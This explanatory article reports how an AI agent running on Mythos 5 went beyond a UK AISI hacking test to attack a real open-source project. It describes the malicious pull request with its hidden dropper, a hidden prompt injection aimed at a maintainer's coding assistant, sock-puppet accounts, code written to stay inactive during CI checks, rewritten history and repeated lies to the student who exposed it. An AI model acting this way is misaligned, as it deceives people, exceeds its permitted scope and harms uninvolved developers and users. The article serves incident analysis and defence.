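# How student Sinan Can Demir exposed the Mythos 5 pull request to the myNetwork project

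## What is a malicious pull request, and who was testing Mythos 5?

In late July 2026 an AI agent offered malicious code to myNetwork, a network-scanning program that a developer publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent ran on Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, and was taking a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. Neither myNetwork nor its developer had any connection with the test. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the code and posted a public warning. The agent replied from two accounts that he was mistaken. The developer sided with Demir and rejected the code. AISI disclosed the episode on 4 August without naming him or the project. Reuters identified both on 20 August, in a story that Carrier Management (2026) carried.

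An agent, in this sense, is an AI model that has tools and a goal and works through many steps by itself.

### From proposal to release

myNetwork is open-source software, which means that anyone can download its source code, read it and suggest changes. The code sits in a repository, where a project keeps its files together with a record of past changes. A maintainer decides which new changes enter the project.

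Strangers cannot normally change someone else's repository directly. In the "fork and pull" arrangement described in GitHub's *Pull requests*, a newcomer makes a copy of the project, called a fork, and can edit it without the project's permission. The newcomer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the edits to the original. Open-source projects like this arrangement because people can contribute without arranging anything beforehand, but so can an attacker.

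GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the page that each pull request has. One part holds the description and comments. Another shows the diff, a line-by-line display of the proposed changes, where reviewers can comment on particular lines. A third gives the results of automatic checks, known as continuous integration (CI), in which the project's servers may build the program with the proposed change, run its tests and scan the code for known faults. The contributor can update the pull request during the discussion, so a reviewer who approved an earlier version may not have read the current one. If the maintainer is satisfied, he or she merges the change into the project's code. Many projects then automatically turn the merged code into installers for ordinary users to download.

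A malicious pull request looks like an ordinary one. It might fix a real bug but also contain a malware dropper, a small piece of code that installs or fetches more malicious code. The dropper can do harm before any merge, because a reviewer who runs the proposed program to test it also runs the dropper. Automatic checks run it too, unless its author has written it to stay inactive on the servers that perform them. The myNetwork pull request included code to keep the dropper inactive there, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Merging it would have endangered first anyone developing the program from its repository and then, through the release process, people who downloaded the installers.

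Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software to reach the people who later use it. For comparison, Reuters cited the NotPetya attack, which paralysed institutions across Ukraine in 2017, and the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, which gave Russian spies access to US government networks. Nothing suggests that myNetwork had anything like that reach. The comparison is about the method, which uses one compromised program to reach users who never dealt with the attacker.

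Much of the protection against such an attack comes from maintainers checking who is contributing, what the contributor has done before and what other users think of the change. An attacker can fake all of this with sock puppets, which are false accounts posing as independent people. Developers also increasingly hand the reading to AI coding assistants, which are vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a text, such as a bug report, so that an AI system reading it will follow them. The agent in AISI's test tried both sock puppets and prompt injection.

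### AISI and Mythos 5

AISI tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, if possible before their public release, and developers cooperate with it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, for instance, AISI was among the outside groups that tried to defeat the new safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that AISI's short first attempt had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would bypass the safeguards in general rather than for a single request.

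Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. Anyone can use Fable 5, and its cyber classifier sends cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. The classifier covers every stage of an intrusion, from scouting a target to moving through its network, and in Anthropic's tests it kept Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and restricted it to approved partners, mostly organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. At launch, Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

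Before the launch, Anthropic had also run an automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, a category that includes deception. Anthropic found a low level in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, the weaker model to which Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with the events of July. But a model with a low overall level can still behave very badly in a few runs, particularly in situations unlike those in the assessment, such as a hacking task lasting more than a day with internet access.

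### The test and its settings

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built to resemble those of real organisations. One of its established ranges, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Unlike a set of short puzzles, a range tests whether a model can complete a long intrusion. It is still easier to attack than a well-defended real network, because nobody is defending it and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms.

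The July test used two versions of a range named "Doing Life". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) calls them DL-v1 and the harder DL-v2, and says the agent that attacked myNetwork was working on DL-v2. The exercise was a capture-the-flag contest, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to OpenAI (2026), whose models AISI was testing at the same time, the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments to reach the final flag. Their instructions named the networks to attack and several systems that were out of bounds. Each agent worked on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with hacking tools, and could write and execute code there without a human approving each step.

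Two of the settings were deliberate and mattered a great deal for what followed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the institute's reasons for both.

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download the tools they needed and work in conditions close to those of a capable human attacker. Without it, a model might fail only because it lacked a program that a real attacker could easily download, and the test would then understate the danger.

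AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers because it wanted to know what the model itself could do. With these filters on, an attack may fail only because a filter blocked it. Anthropic calls switching them off standard for cybersecurity evaluations and ran its own models the same way.

AISI correctly stresses that the public does not encounter these models in this combination. That caveat is weaker for Mythos 5, however, because some approved organisations can get it in a similar state. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) points out that the version given to Glasswing partners also lacks the classifiers built into Fable 5.

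The agent did not escape from AISI's sandbox, because AISI had chosen to allow internet access. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted code, and this one separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI found no attempt to break out of it or to attack the institute itself. Some early coverage described an escape, but Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* corrected the point within days. The confusion is understandable, because other incidents that summer did involve failed containment. OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws in their test environment and gone on to hack the AI company Hugging Face, and a configuration mistake at the testing firm Irregular had connected models to the internet when they should have had no access.

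The software developer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions around the agents, and found attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising under those conditions. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. General security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

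The instructions were also flawed. They did not tell the agents which uses of the internet were off limits, and AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need telling. Some runs on DL-v2 also received the instructions for DL-v1 by mistake. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, an analysis for the security company Socket, the text ruled out the intended way into the network, so an agent that followed it had no permitted route to the flag. A reader's comment on a blog post about the case quotes another line that probably did not help, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

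*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the post by the security specialist Schneier (2026), concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules and did not break them. This seems right for their use of the internet. It is harder to accept for an attack on a stranger's software, because the instructions specified which networks to attack and myNetwork was not among them. The faulty text cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

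### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI defines an unsanctioned action as one an agent takes on the live internet outside the scope of the test. It searched all 122 runs, which contain 212,840 messages, for such actions using automated scanning and human analysts. The material includes reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
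|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

AISI counted ten affected runs and attributed both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to one of them, which leaves nine for Mythos 5. AISI has not named the other five models.

The table does not show that Mythos 5 is about seven times as likely to misbehave as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News warned early on that 17 against 2 is "a count, not a rate". Dividing by the number of runs gives a rate, but it does not account for any differences in test conditions. AISI has not shown that the two models faced the harder range equally often or received the faulty instructions in the same proportion, and it does not present the figures as a comparison.

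The runs also influenced one another. One Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub access token in a public place. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board, where they left working instructions for later agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's first unsanctioned action also began with an exposed GitHub token, left by another developer's agent. Its second was to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, although the set-up did not work. If the 78 runs of these two models had been alike and independent, a gap as wide as nine to one would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Since one run could create opportunities for unsanctioned actions in the next, this calculation is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

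For a similar reason, the 19 actions represent fewer than 19 separate incidents. AISI counts each distinct type of conduct within a run, so a single plan can produce several actions. The commenter below Schneier's post went through the tables in AISI's technical report and found that seven of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 run, the 34.5-hour run in which the agent targeted myNetwork. Researching the maintainers, disguising the agent's identity, attempting the supply-chain attack and sending deceptive emails each count once in that run. Other entries repeat the same technique, such as the four Mythos 5 runs that each used a public tunnelling service to expose local attack tools to the internet.

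## Why did the agent attack myNetwork, and what did its pull request contain?

The agent turned to myNetwork after its attempts on the permitted networks failed. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the agent then noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, and searched the site for the software it believed the machine was downloading. The search led it to two developers unconnected to AISI or the test, one of whom was the maintainer of myNetwork.

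The agent planned to hide malicious code in the maintainer's software, wait for an automatic update to install it on a machine inside the range, and take control of that machine so it could continue towards the flag. AISI had never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and regards the deception as a by-product of the agent trying to complete its task.

The agent's working notes are the best evidence of the reasoning behind this plan. A run this long produces more text than a model can hold at once, so the model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published the summary from shortly before the pull request, with the names removed, in AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They also wrote corrections into it for later experiments, which make it easier to see where the agent had gone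 wrong.

### How the agent chose its target

The range had a theme, and the agent searched GitHub for words connected with it. According to The Hacker News, the name of one repository matched. This proved very little, because GitHub holds hundreds of millions of repositories and a search for almost any ordinary word will find something. The agent also treated the match as evidence, but it had found the repository by searching for theme words, so the resemblance to the theme was not further evidence of the repository's origin. Järviniemi and colleagues make this objection to Mythos 5's later justifications.

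The matching repository led the agent to a second developer, the maintainer of myNetwork. In their corrections, Järviniemi and colleagues describe the connection between the two developers' accounts as an incidental cross-reference. An email address made the maintainer look like a promising target.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as github.com into the numerical addresses computers use to find one another. A network often has its own DNS server, which keeps each answer in a cache for a while in case another machine needs it. Anyone who can examine the cache can see which names machines on the network have looked up recently, and an attacker can use that to guess what software they run. The cache does not normally show which machine looked up a name, or why.

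The agent found the domain of the maintainer's email address (the part after the @ sign) in the test network's cache, and took this as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise. But the domain belonged to a mail provider and was shared by all its customers, so the match was no more evidence of a link to this maintainer than to any other customer.

The cache also contained several GitHub addresses, including one meant for automated programs, which something on the network looked up every minute or two. Mythos 5 later took this to be a bot watching the maintainer's projects from inside the range. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that one can't tell from a shared cache whether the maintainer was contacting GitHub from inside the range, or whether the lookups had anything to do with this maintainer. Many development tools and update checkers routinely contact GitHub.

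Even if the maintainer had really been connected to the range, the attack would still have required a machine inside the range to install new versions of the maintainer's software. In its notes, the agent assumed that a merge would produce a new release, the range would install it automatically, and the infected machine would report back. According to the corrections, nothing in the range used these releases.

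The closest thing to evidence for this last step was the download count, which was only two or three for each release. Mythos 5 later argued that such low, uniform counts looked like automated staging. But small hobby projects often have few downloads, and the count does not show who downloaded the releases. Järviniemi and colleagues call it negligible evidence that machines in the range did so.

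The agent also mistook the maintainer for an AI, which affected how it attacked. One of the maintainer's repositories contained a file named CLAUDE.md, in which developers leave standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. The agent wrote in its notes that the maintainer "is a Claude Code AI agent". In fact the maintainer was a person who used Claude Code, as many programmers do. The agent then interpreted other facts to fit its mistake. An outsider had earlier reported a problem with the software and received no answer, and the agent noted that the supposed AI maintainer might ignore such reports or run on a slow schedule. It is at least as likely that a person with a hobby project had not got round to replying.

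AISI later recreated the situation in a simulation and asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. The model cited the CLAUDE.md file in 90% of its answers, the DNS lookups in 86%, the low download counts in 43% and the match with the theme in 21%. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this argument is circular, because it assumes that the designers intended an attack on outside software. The misconfigured task prompt may have encouraged it. The model gave these answers after the event, so they may not match the reasoning behind its original choice. If they do, the maintainer's use of Claude influenced that choice more than the keyword that started the search.

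The agent could also have given more weight to the evidence against the theory. AISI put Opus 5, another Anthropic model, in the same position. Opus 5 noted in its reasoning that the maintainer's repositories were generic and had no link to the range, but it too eventually stated that the maintainer was simulated.

The Hacker News judges the agent's reasoning "wrong at every link". The inferences were wrong, but the observations behind them were mostly accurate. The word did match, the domain was in the cache and the file existed. The agent erred by treating common facts as distinctive, then basing one weak inference on another until it had a reason to attack a stranger.

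### The maintainer and miraholt31

A network scanner such as myNetwork finds the devices on a network and may also show which services they offer. Administrators use scanners to keep track of their equipment, and intruders use them to look for a way in. Scanners normally run on a machine inside the network, so a compromised copy would give an attacker a useful starting point there. This made the agent's plan somewhat plausible on the surface, since a computer in a simulated company could reasonably have a scanner on it.

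Before opening the pull request, the agent researched both developers from public sources. According to The Hacker News, the agent confirmed that one email address was live and studied the record of past changes to estimate when its target would be online. An open-source repository's history makes this easy because it shows who made each change and when.

The agent also copied the two developers' repositories to study the code. It noted that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools and invited contributions, and that the project had received a run of updates shortly before the exercise. It took the updates as another sign of preparation for the test. It also noted that GitHub's own servers built the software. A build server inside the range might have run the malicious code as soon as the pull request arrived, but with GitHub building the software, the agent needed to get the code into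 a release.

The agent needed a GitHub account to submit anything. GitHub suspended the first two it created, but the third remained open, and the agent used it to pose as a contributor named miraholt31. It bypassed GitHub's sign-up checks to do this. It later wrote its code to stay inactive during the project's automatic checks.

miraholt31 had no history that could persuade a maintainer to trust the account. With a large or sensitive change, that would be an obvious warning sign. With a small repair it is much less so, because newcomers to open source often begin with exactly this kind of contribution. The agent had chosen a role in which a maintainer expects to meet strangers.

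### A working fix with a dropper inside

Willison transcribed a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the pull request is titled "Fix crash by adding fallback". A fallback is code that runs when the normal method fails, so the program can continue. In the diagram, the agent's account also comments, "I did a quick self-review and believe this is ready to merge."

The fix worked, according to The Hacker News, but the same change contained a malware dropper. According to the agent's notes, the hidden code was meant to download and run a second program each time the application started. That program would give the agent remote control of the computer. Reviewers would see only the dropper in the diff, not the program it fetched.

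When it wrote these notes, the agent intended to serve the second program from its own test machine, which accepted no connections from the internet, so a computer elsewhere could not have fetched it. This plan makes sense if the agent expected its victim to be inside the range. The agent evidently changed the plan, because it later gained brief access to the sandbox of an outsider who ran its code. The pull request also changed, and its original dropper was the first of three versions.

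A real fix is good cover mainly because it passes the check a reviewer is most likely to make, which is whether the crash has stopped. The maintainer could run the new version, see that it no longer crashed, and reasonably believe the contributor. The project's automatic tests would tend to support that belief, since the program still did everything it was supposed to do. The maintainer could find the dropper only by reading the diff carefully to see whether the change did anything else.

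Fixing a crash also gave miraholt31 a reason to edit the program's start-up code. The agent wanted its hidden code to run at start-up, and a stranger who changes start-up code without a stated purpose invites suspicion. The word "fallback" may have helped too, because code that handles a failure often takes unusual steps, such as looking elsewhere for a missing component. An extra instruction to fetch something is less noticeable there than it would be in a correction to the help text.

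Including a useful fix also gives the maintainer a reason to accept an attacker's change. People who run small open-source projects often do so unpaid in their spare time, and a ready-made fix saves them work. If they reject it, they still have the bug. A purely malicious change would have to rely on the maintainer's inattention.

The agent's notes show that it had also considered creating demand for its fix. It planned to report a bug first and, if nobody responded, submit a fix with the payload inside. The report would make the fix look necessary and would itself seem sincere once the fix followed.

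### The issue on myPhotos

SC Media reports that the agent also opened an issue on myPhotos, another of the maintainer's projects. This second route did not depend on a merge. An issue is a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature. It changes no code, so it needs no approval, and on most public projects anyone with a GitHub account can open one.

The agent's notes describe a bug report with a believable title and references to real parts of the software. The report contained two traps. In the visible text, the agent asked the maintainer to run a script to reproduce the bug. The script looked like a harmless network diagnostic and did display some network information, but it also downloaded the remote-control program and started it in the background.

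The other trap was a prompt injection aimed at the maintainer's Claude Code. The agent hid it from people viewing the page and presented its instructions as a required procedure for handling bug reports.

Prompt injection can work because a language model receives both its user's request and the material it has to read as text. If a developer asks an assistant to look into a bug report that contains something resembling an instruction, the assistant has to recognise that the instruction did not come from the developer, and models do not always do so. This can be serious with a coding assistant, which often works on the developer's own computer and can run programs there. An assistant that obeyed the hidden text could have given up control of the maintainer's machine even if nobody merged any code. Claude Code runs on Anthropic's models, so one Anthropic model was in effect trying to hijack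 another.

The injection could succeed only if the maintainer let the assistant read the issue and the assistant followed the hidden text without the maintainer stopping it. The first condition looked almost certain to be met because the agent mistakenly believed that the maintainer was also an AI agent. An automated maintainer would presumably read every new issue, whereas a human might not open this one for weeks.

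The pull request began as the agent's fallback to the issue, but accounts differ on whether both targeted the same repository. According to the agent's notes, it had already posted the issue, was checking every few minutes for a response, and planned the pull request for the same repository. SC Media places the issue on myPhotos and the pull request on myNetwork. Both accounts can be right if the agent changed its plan after writing the notes, which also list another of the maintainer's repositories as a possible way in.

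The agent also emailed both developers under invented identities and made five file transfers, according to the diagram that Willison transcribed. SC Media reports that some of the emails carried malicious downloads meant to obtain GitHub credentials so that the agent could merge the pull request itself. The agent also left a message, made to look like a bot's output, for the next AI agent that came across it. In the message, it falsely claimed that the pull request had been approved and only needed someone to merge it.

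## How did Demir find the malware and check that he was right?

Demir, from Konya, Turkey, was then a third-year student. After more than 20 internship rejections over the summer, he turned to GitHub in the last week of July to build a portfolio to show employers. Some people in the technology industry treat a programmer's GitHub activity as a sign of how productive they would be at work, according to Reuters, which interviewed Demir. He found a set of projects that looked as though they could use help, including myNetwork.

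Few people other than the maintainer read a small program's pull requests. Demir had a reason to, because he was a newcomer looking for something to fix, and pull requests show what needs doing and whether somebody else is already doing it. The agent had also posed as a newcomer, offering a small fix.

Demir posted a warning on the project's page: "The PR contains a hidden malware dropper." Reuters took these words from the archived exchange. AISI's diagram, as Willison transcribed it, attributes a blunter version to PERSON_C, whom SC Media identifies as Demir: "This PR should not be merged, it contains malware!" AISI probably paraphrased him. The archived wording is more useful to a maintainer because they can check the diff for specific evidence, namely hidden code that installs or fetches something else.

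### Reading the diff

Demir probably made the accusation after only reading the code. According to SC Media, he ran it in a sandbox and consulted Claude after the agent's two accounts had replied to him. Neither outlet reports which line first made him suspicious.

Reading code on a web page is safe because the code does nothing until someone runs it. A program that lists the devices on a network has no need to download a second program and start it without telling the user, least of all in a crash fix. A reviewer who reads such code can therefore recommend rejection without knowing what the second program does or whether the crash fix works.

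But the second program is not in the diff, and the attacker can replace it at any time. From the diff alone, Demir could tell that the change would run someone else's hidden code, but not whether that code would steal passwords, open the computer to remote control or do nothing.

A reader can also misjudge the code. Plenty of honest software downloads components or updates itself, and a network scanner normally opens connections and calls system tools, so lines that would look alarming in a calculator app may look ordinary in myNetwork. The concealment makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, but telling concealed code from clumsy code takes some experience, particularly in a project the reader has just discovered.

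A diff can also change after someone has read it. iTnews reports that after the warning, the agent replaced its payload with a new variant while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which draws on AISI's technical report, adds that the agent rewrote parts of the pull request's history. Someone who then opened the page to check Demir's claim might have seen different code from what he had read and concluded that he was wrong.

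Git, the system that records changes in a GitHub repository, gives each recorded version an identifier computed from its contents. If an author rewrites the history, the rewritten versions get new identifiers. A reviewer who quoted the old identifier and kept a copy of the code can still show what the accusation referred to.

### Second thoughts

Both accounts replied with detailed arguments that Demir had misread the code. He told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." His warning survives in the archive, but the evidence for his doubts and private checks is his own later account.

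Demir's doubts were reasonable. The accused contributor's denial should not have counted for much, since guilty and innocent contributors both deny such things. But the second account was pretending to be an engineer with no stake in the matter who had read the same code and found it clean, which would be a better reason to reconsider. A false accusation would also have become part of the public record that Demir had gone to GitHub to improve.

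Demir assumed throughout that the hacker was human. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters, adding that he had not thought an AI could lie to real developers. He was shocked to learn that it was an AI, which he found out only when AISI contacted him. The agent had also mistaken the maintainer for an AI.

Demir's mistake did not invalidate his technical checks, because a dropper does the same thing no matter who wrote it. The mistake may have made the social pressure stronger, because someone who knows that one AI system can run several accounts has less reason to treat two accounts as two separate opinions.

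The experience made him more sympathetic to the view that the leading AI companies should develop the technology more cautiously. "They need to understand it better, rather than improving it further," he said.

### Running the code

According to SC Media, Demir then ran the code in his own sandbox. The reprinted Reuters story mentions only his use of Claude, so SC Media is the only source for this check.

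In such a test, the tester records what the program does and looks for new files, new processes and connections to unfamiliar servers, then asks whether the program's stated purpose explains them.

The fake network diagnostic from the agent's bug report was meant to work much like the dropper, so it shows what such a recording might contain. According to the notes Järviniemi and colleagues published, the script saved its second program in the computer's temporary folder, as a hidden file whose name made it look like part of the diagnostic tool. An ordinary user would see only the network information, but a tester recording the run would also see the new file, the extra process and the connection to the server.

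If a program is seen installing itself and contacting a stranger's server, the argument is more or less over. Its author can dispute a reader's interpretation of a line of code, but this behavior is much harder to explain away. Demir had begun to wonder whether he had misunderstood the code, so this was the right kind of evidence to look for.

A run in which nothing happens is much weaker evidence, for several reasons:

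- Malware can check where it is running. The code that kept the dropper inactive during the project's automatic checks might have done the same in a tester's sandbox.
- The download may fail. Under the agent's first plan, an outsider could not have fetched the second program and would have seen an attempted connection at most.
- The tester may have the wrong system. The agent's notes list separate programs for Linux and Windows, and code meant for one will usually not run on the other.

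A sandbox run also gives evidence only about the version tested. The pull request went through three versions of the dropper, and SC Media does not specify which one Demir ran. His result supports the accusation he had already made, but it could not show whether a later replacement was also malicious.

### Asking Claude

Demir also asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him evaluate the code, and Reuters reports that he stood by his suspicions after Claude confirmed them. He did not know that the code came from an Anthropic model.

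A chatbot can explain unfamiliar functions, decode text that an author has deliberately scrambled, and describe step by step what a piece of code would do. Demir could check such an explanation against the diff. If Claude pointed to a line that downloaded a file and another that executed it, he could find both lines himself. An explanation he could check this way would have been much more useful than a bare verdict that the code was malicious.

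The answer also depends on what the user supplies. Claude would not have seen the second program unless Demir had captured it and passed it on. If he had pasted only the suspicious lines, Claude could not have told him whether code elsewhere in the project gave them an innocent purpose. Chatbots also tend to lean towards the view a question suggests, whether the user asks "Is this a malware dropper?" or begins with the other side's denial. It is safer to paste the code and ask only what it does. Neither outlet gives the wording of Demir's question or the version of Claude he used.

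Claude's opinion may not have been independent evidence either. If Demir told Claude what he had seen in the sandbox, its agreement partly repeated his own finding.

In AISI's follow-up study, Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, whether the maintainer was a real person. All of them sometimes supported their answers with invalid arguments. That question was harder than Demir's, because the models had to infer a stranger's identity from scattered traces, whereas you can often work out what a short piece of code does by reading it. Still, a model can give detailed reasons for a wrong answer, so detail alone is not a reason to trust it.

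Prompt injection was also a real risk in this case, because the agent's bug report contained hidden instructions in an HTML comment, which is text in a page's source that browsers do not display. Someone who copied the visible report into a chatbot would leave the comment out, but someone who supplied the raw text or let a coding assistant fetch the report from GitHub would include it. Unlike a coding assistant, an ordinary chat without tools cannot run anything on the user's computer, so the likely harm there is a misleading answer.

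Demir had reason to ask Claude. He was a student arguing alone against what seemed to be two more experienced people, and he wanted another reader. Claude's answer was correct, but the diff and the sandbox run are better grounds for his conclusion because other people could repeat both checks without trusting him or Claude.

### The bug report on myPhotos

While investigating the pull request, Demir also found the issue that the agent had opened on myPhotos, the maintainer's other project, according to SC Media. The outlet does not explain how he found it. He could easily have browsed the maintainer's other projects on GitHub or looked through the suspicious account's public activity. The second method would probably have worked, because the agent's notes show that it used one account for the bug report and planned to use the same account for the pull request.

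This discovery was stronger evidence of intent than the other checks provided. The agent later claimed that the malicious code was left over from private testing. That is just about believable for a single pull request, since programmers sometimes submit test code by accident. It is much less believable if the same contributor has also posted a bug report that asks people to run a disguised script and contains hidden instructions for their AI tools, because nobody writes such a report by accident.

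### Whose sandbox did the agent enter?

At some point the agent briefly gained access to the sandbox of a person testing its code, labeled "a suspicious third-party user" in AISI's diagram. In Chaos Labs' account, the tester had noticed one of the malicious issues and ran its code in a Docker container, a widely used kind of isolated environment. The agent obtained root access, the highest level of control, inside the container. It looked around, tried to make its access last, and watched for GitHub credentials. It recovered nothing, and AISI found no evidence that it got out of the container or reached anything else.

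Testers who cut the sandbox off from the internet learn less, because the dropper cannot fetch its second program. Leaving the connection open may let them see the whole attack, but the attacker may get control of the sandbox while they watch. This tester's container must have had some connection to the outside, because the agent could not have controlled it without one.

The container limited the damage, but only because it held nothing the agent could use. If the tester had been logged in to GitHub inside it, the agent might have taken over the tester's account. A real person's account would have been more persuasive than an invented reviewer, and might have given the agent access to the tester's projects. A container is also weaker protection than a virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer, because a container shares the core of the host's operating system. Careless settings or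 a flaw in that core can let a program escape.

Demir is the obvious candidate for the tester, but this is unproven. SC Media reports that he found the myPhotos issue and ran code in his own sandbox, and it would be a coincidence if two strangers had done both things within three days on such obscure projects. But the diagram labels the person who gave the public warning PERSON_C and does not use that label for the tester. Chaos Labs calls the tester "another GitHub user", and AISI's public post refers only to a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

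The code that let the agent in was probably the script from a bug report, not the pull request, since both the diagram and Chaos Labs connect the access with a malicious issue. However, SC Media describes Demir's sandbox run as a check on his original conclusion, which was about the pull request. He may have tested both pieces of code, or two people may each have tested one.

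## How did the agent try to discredit his warning?

The agent denied that the pull request contained anything harmful, replaced the code Demir had complained about, and invented a second person to take its side. In the messages that have become public, it did not attack Demir's character or motives.

AISI's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours and marks the opening of the pull request and Demir's warning. Willison's transcription gives no hour for either, so the order of events is better established than their timing, though accounts differ on parts of the order too.

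Sources differ on what happened just before the warning. Anthropic published its own analysis of this run in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), an outside developer ran other code that the agent had uploaded and then warned the maintainers. SC Media, however, reports that Demir ran code only after the agent had replied. If Anthropic's outside developer was Demir, he had already tested some of the agent's code when its two accounts began telling him he was wrong.

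### The denial and the rewritten history

In AISI's diagram, miraholt31 answers the warning with "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." This denied exactly what Demir had alleged when he called the code a dropper, which is a program that downloads and executes other code. The denial was false and easy to check against the diff.

Constantin also quotes the agent as saying "I don't think your warning is fair", and reports that the agent said this to the maintainer. The warning in the thread came from Demir, so either the agent was replying to him or the maintainer had also raised a concern by then.

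The agent also made the denial harder to check. The Hacker News reports that the agent force-pushed a rewritten branch history to erase the evidence. A branch is a sequence of recorded changes, called commits. Contributors normally push new commits to GitHub, which adds them to the end of the branch and rejects any push that would remove existing ones. A force-push overrides this and replaces the published branch with the contributor's version.

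Force-pushing has honest uses. Contributors often do it to tidy up a messy series of commits before a merge, and some projects ask them to. The agent could force-push without the maintainer's permission because the branch belonged to its own fork. After a force-push, the pull request's diff compares the project with the new version, so the old lines disappear from the page where most reviewers look. Correcting the code with an ordinary push would have kept the old lines in the list of commits.

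The method leaves traces, however. GitHub normally records a force-push in the pull request's discussion, with the identifiers of the versions before and after. A maintainer who saw this entry soon after an accusation of malware could reasonably ask why the contributor had replaced the history when a visible correction would have been simpler. GitHub also emails comments to people who follow a discussion, and those copies don't change if someone later edits the comments on the page. Reuters corroborated Demir's story through archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

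The agent may have edited its posts as well as its code. AISI says only that the agent edited its "earlier activity" to look harmless after the public challenge. *AI Security Incident Case*, an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS, describes the agent changing the text of a post to conceal the payload after a real person questioned it. That post could be one of the malicious bug reports, which also contained code.

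### Three payloads and a new excuse

The rewritten branch was no safer than the original. According to The Hacker News, the agent replaced the dropper twice, each time after somebody on the thread had caught the previous version. The pull request was still open both times, and the agent disguised the attack again instead of withdrawing the code.

At some point miraholt31 also changed its story, to the excuse that the malicious code was left over from private testing.

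The excuse contradicts the denial. If nothing in the pull request downloaded or executed anything, there was no malicious test code to leave behind. Anyone who read the thread from the beginning could have noticed the contradiction without understanding the code.

On its own, though, the excuse was the more dangerous of the two lies. It let the agent admit what Demir could prove, give an innocent reason for rewriting the branch, and keep a merge possible. A maintainer who believed it might confirm that the lines Demir had objected to were gone, but read the new ones less suspiciously.

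Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, gives a different order, in which the maintainer rejected the submission first and the agent then uploaded a rewritten version and used a second account to argue for it. AISI and The Hacker News both report that the agent rewrote the submission after a public challenge, and The Hacker News says the maintainer closed the pull request despite everything the agent had tried. AISI has the complete record of the run, so its order is more likely to be right. The accounts would agree if the maintainer had objected to the code before formally closing the pull request.

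miraholt31 kept insisting that the maintainer merge the change, according to SC Media. AISI found that the agent also considered adopting a fresh identity to continue. It never conceded the argument. Deutscher quotes Anthropic's finding that the run ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process, "while continuing to pressure the maintainers to approve the change".

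### Lena Brandt

The second account was lbrandt-dev. Reuters identifies the persona as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer based in Germany, and SC Media reports that she claimed to use myNetwork. She wrote that she had reviewed the code herself and that the update would be helpful. In AISI's diagram, her comment reads, "I don't see any download or malware in the diff."

According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's diagram, the agent planned to post this comment a few minutes after miraholt31's rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated." miraholt31 then publicly thanked lbrandt-dev for "the independent verification".

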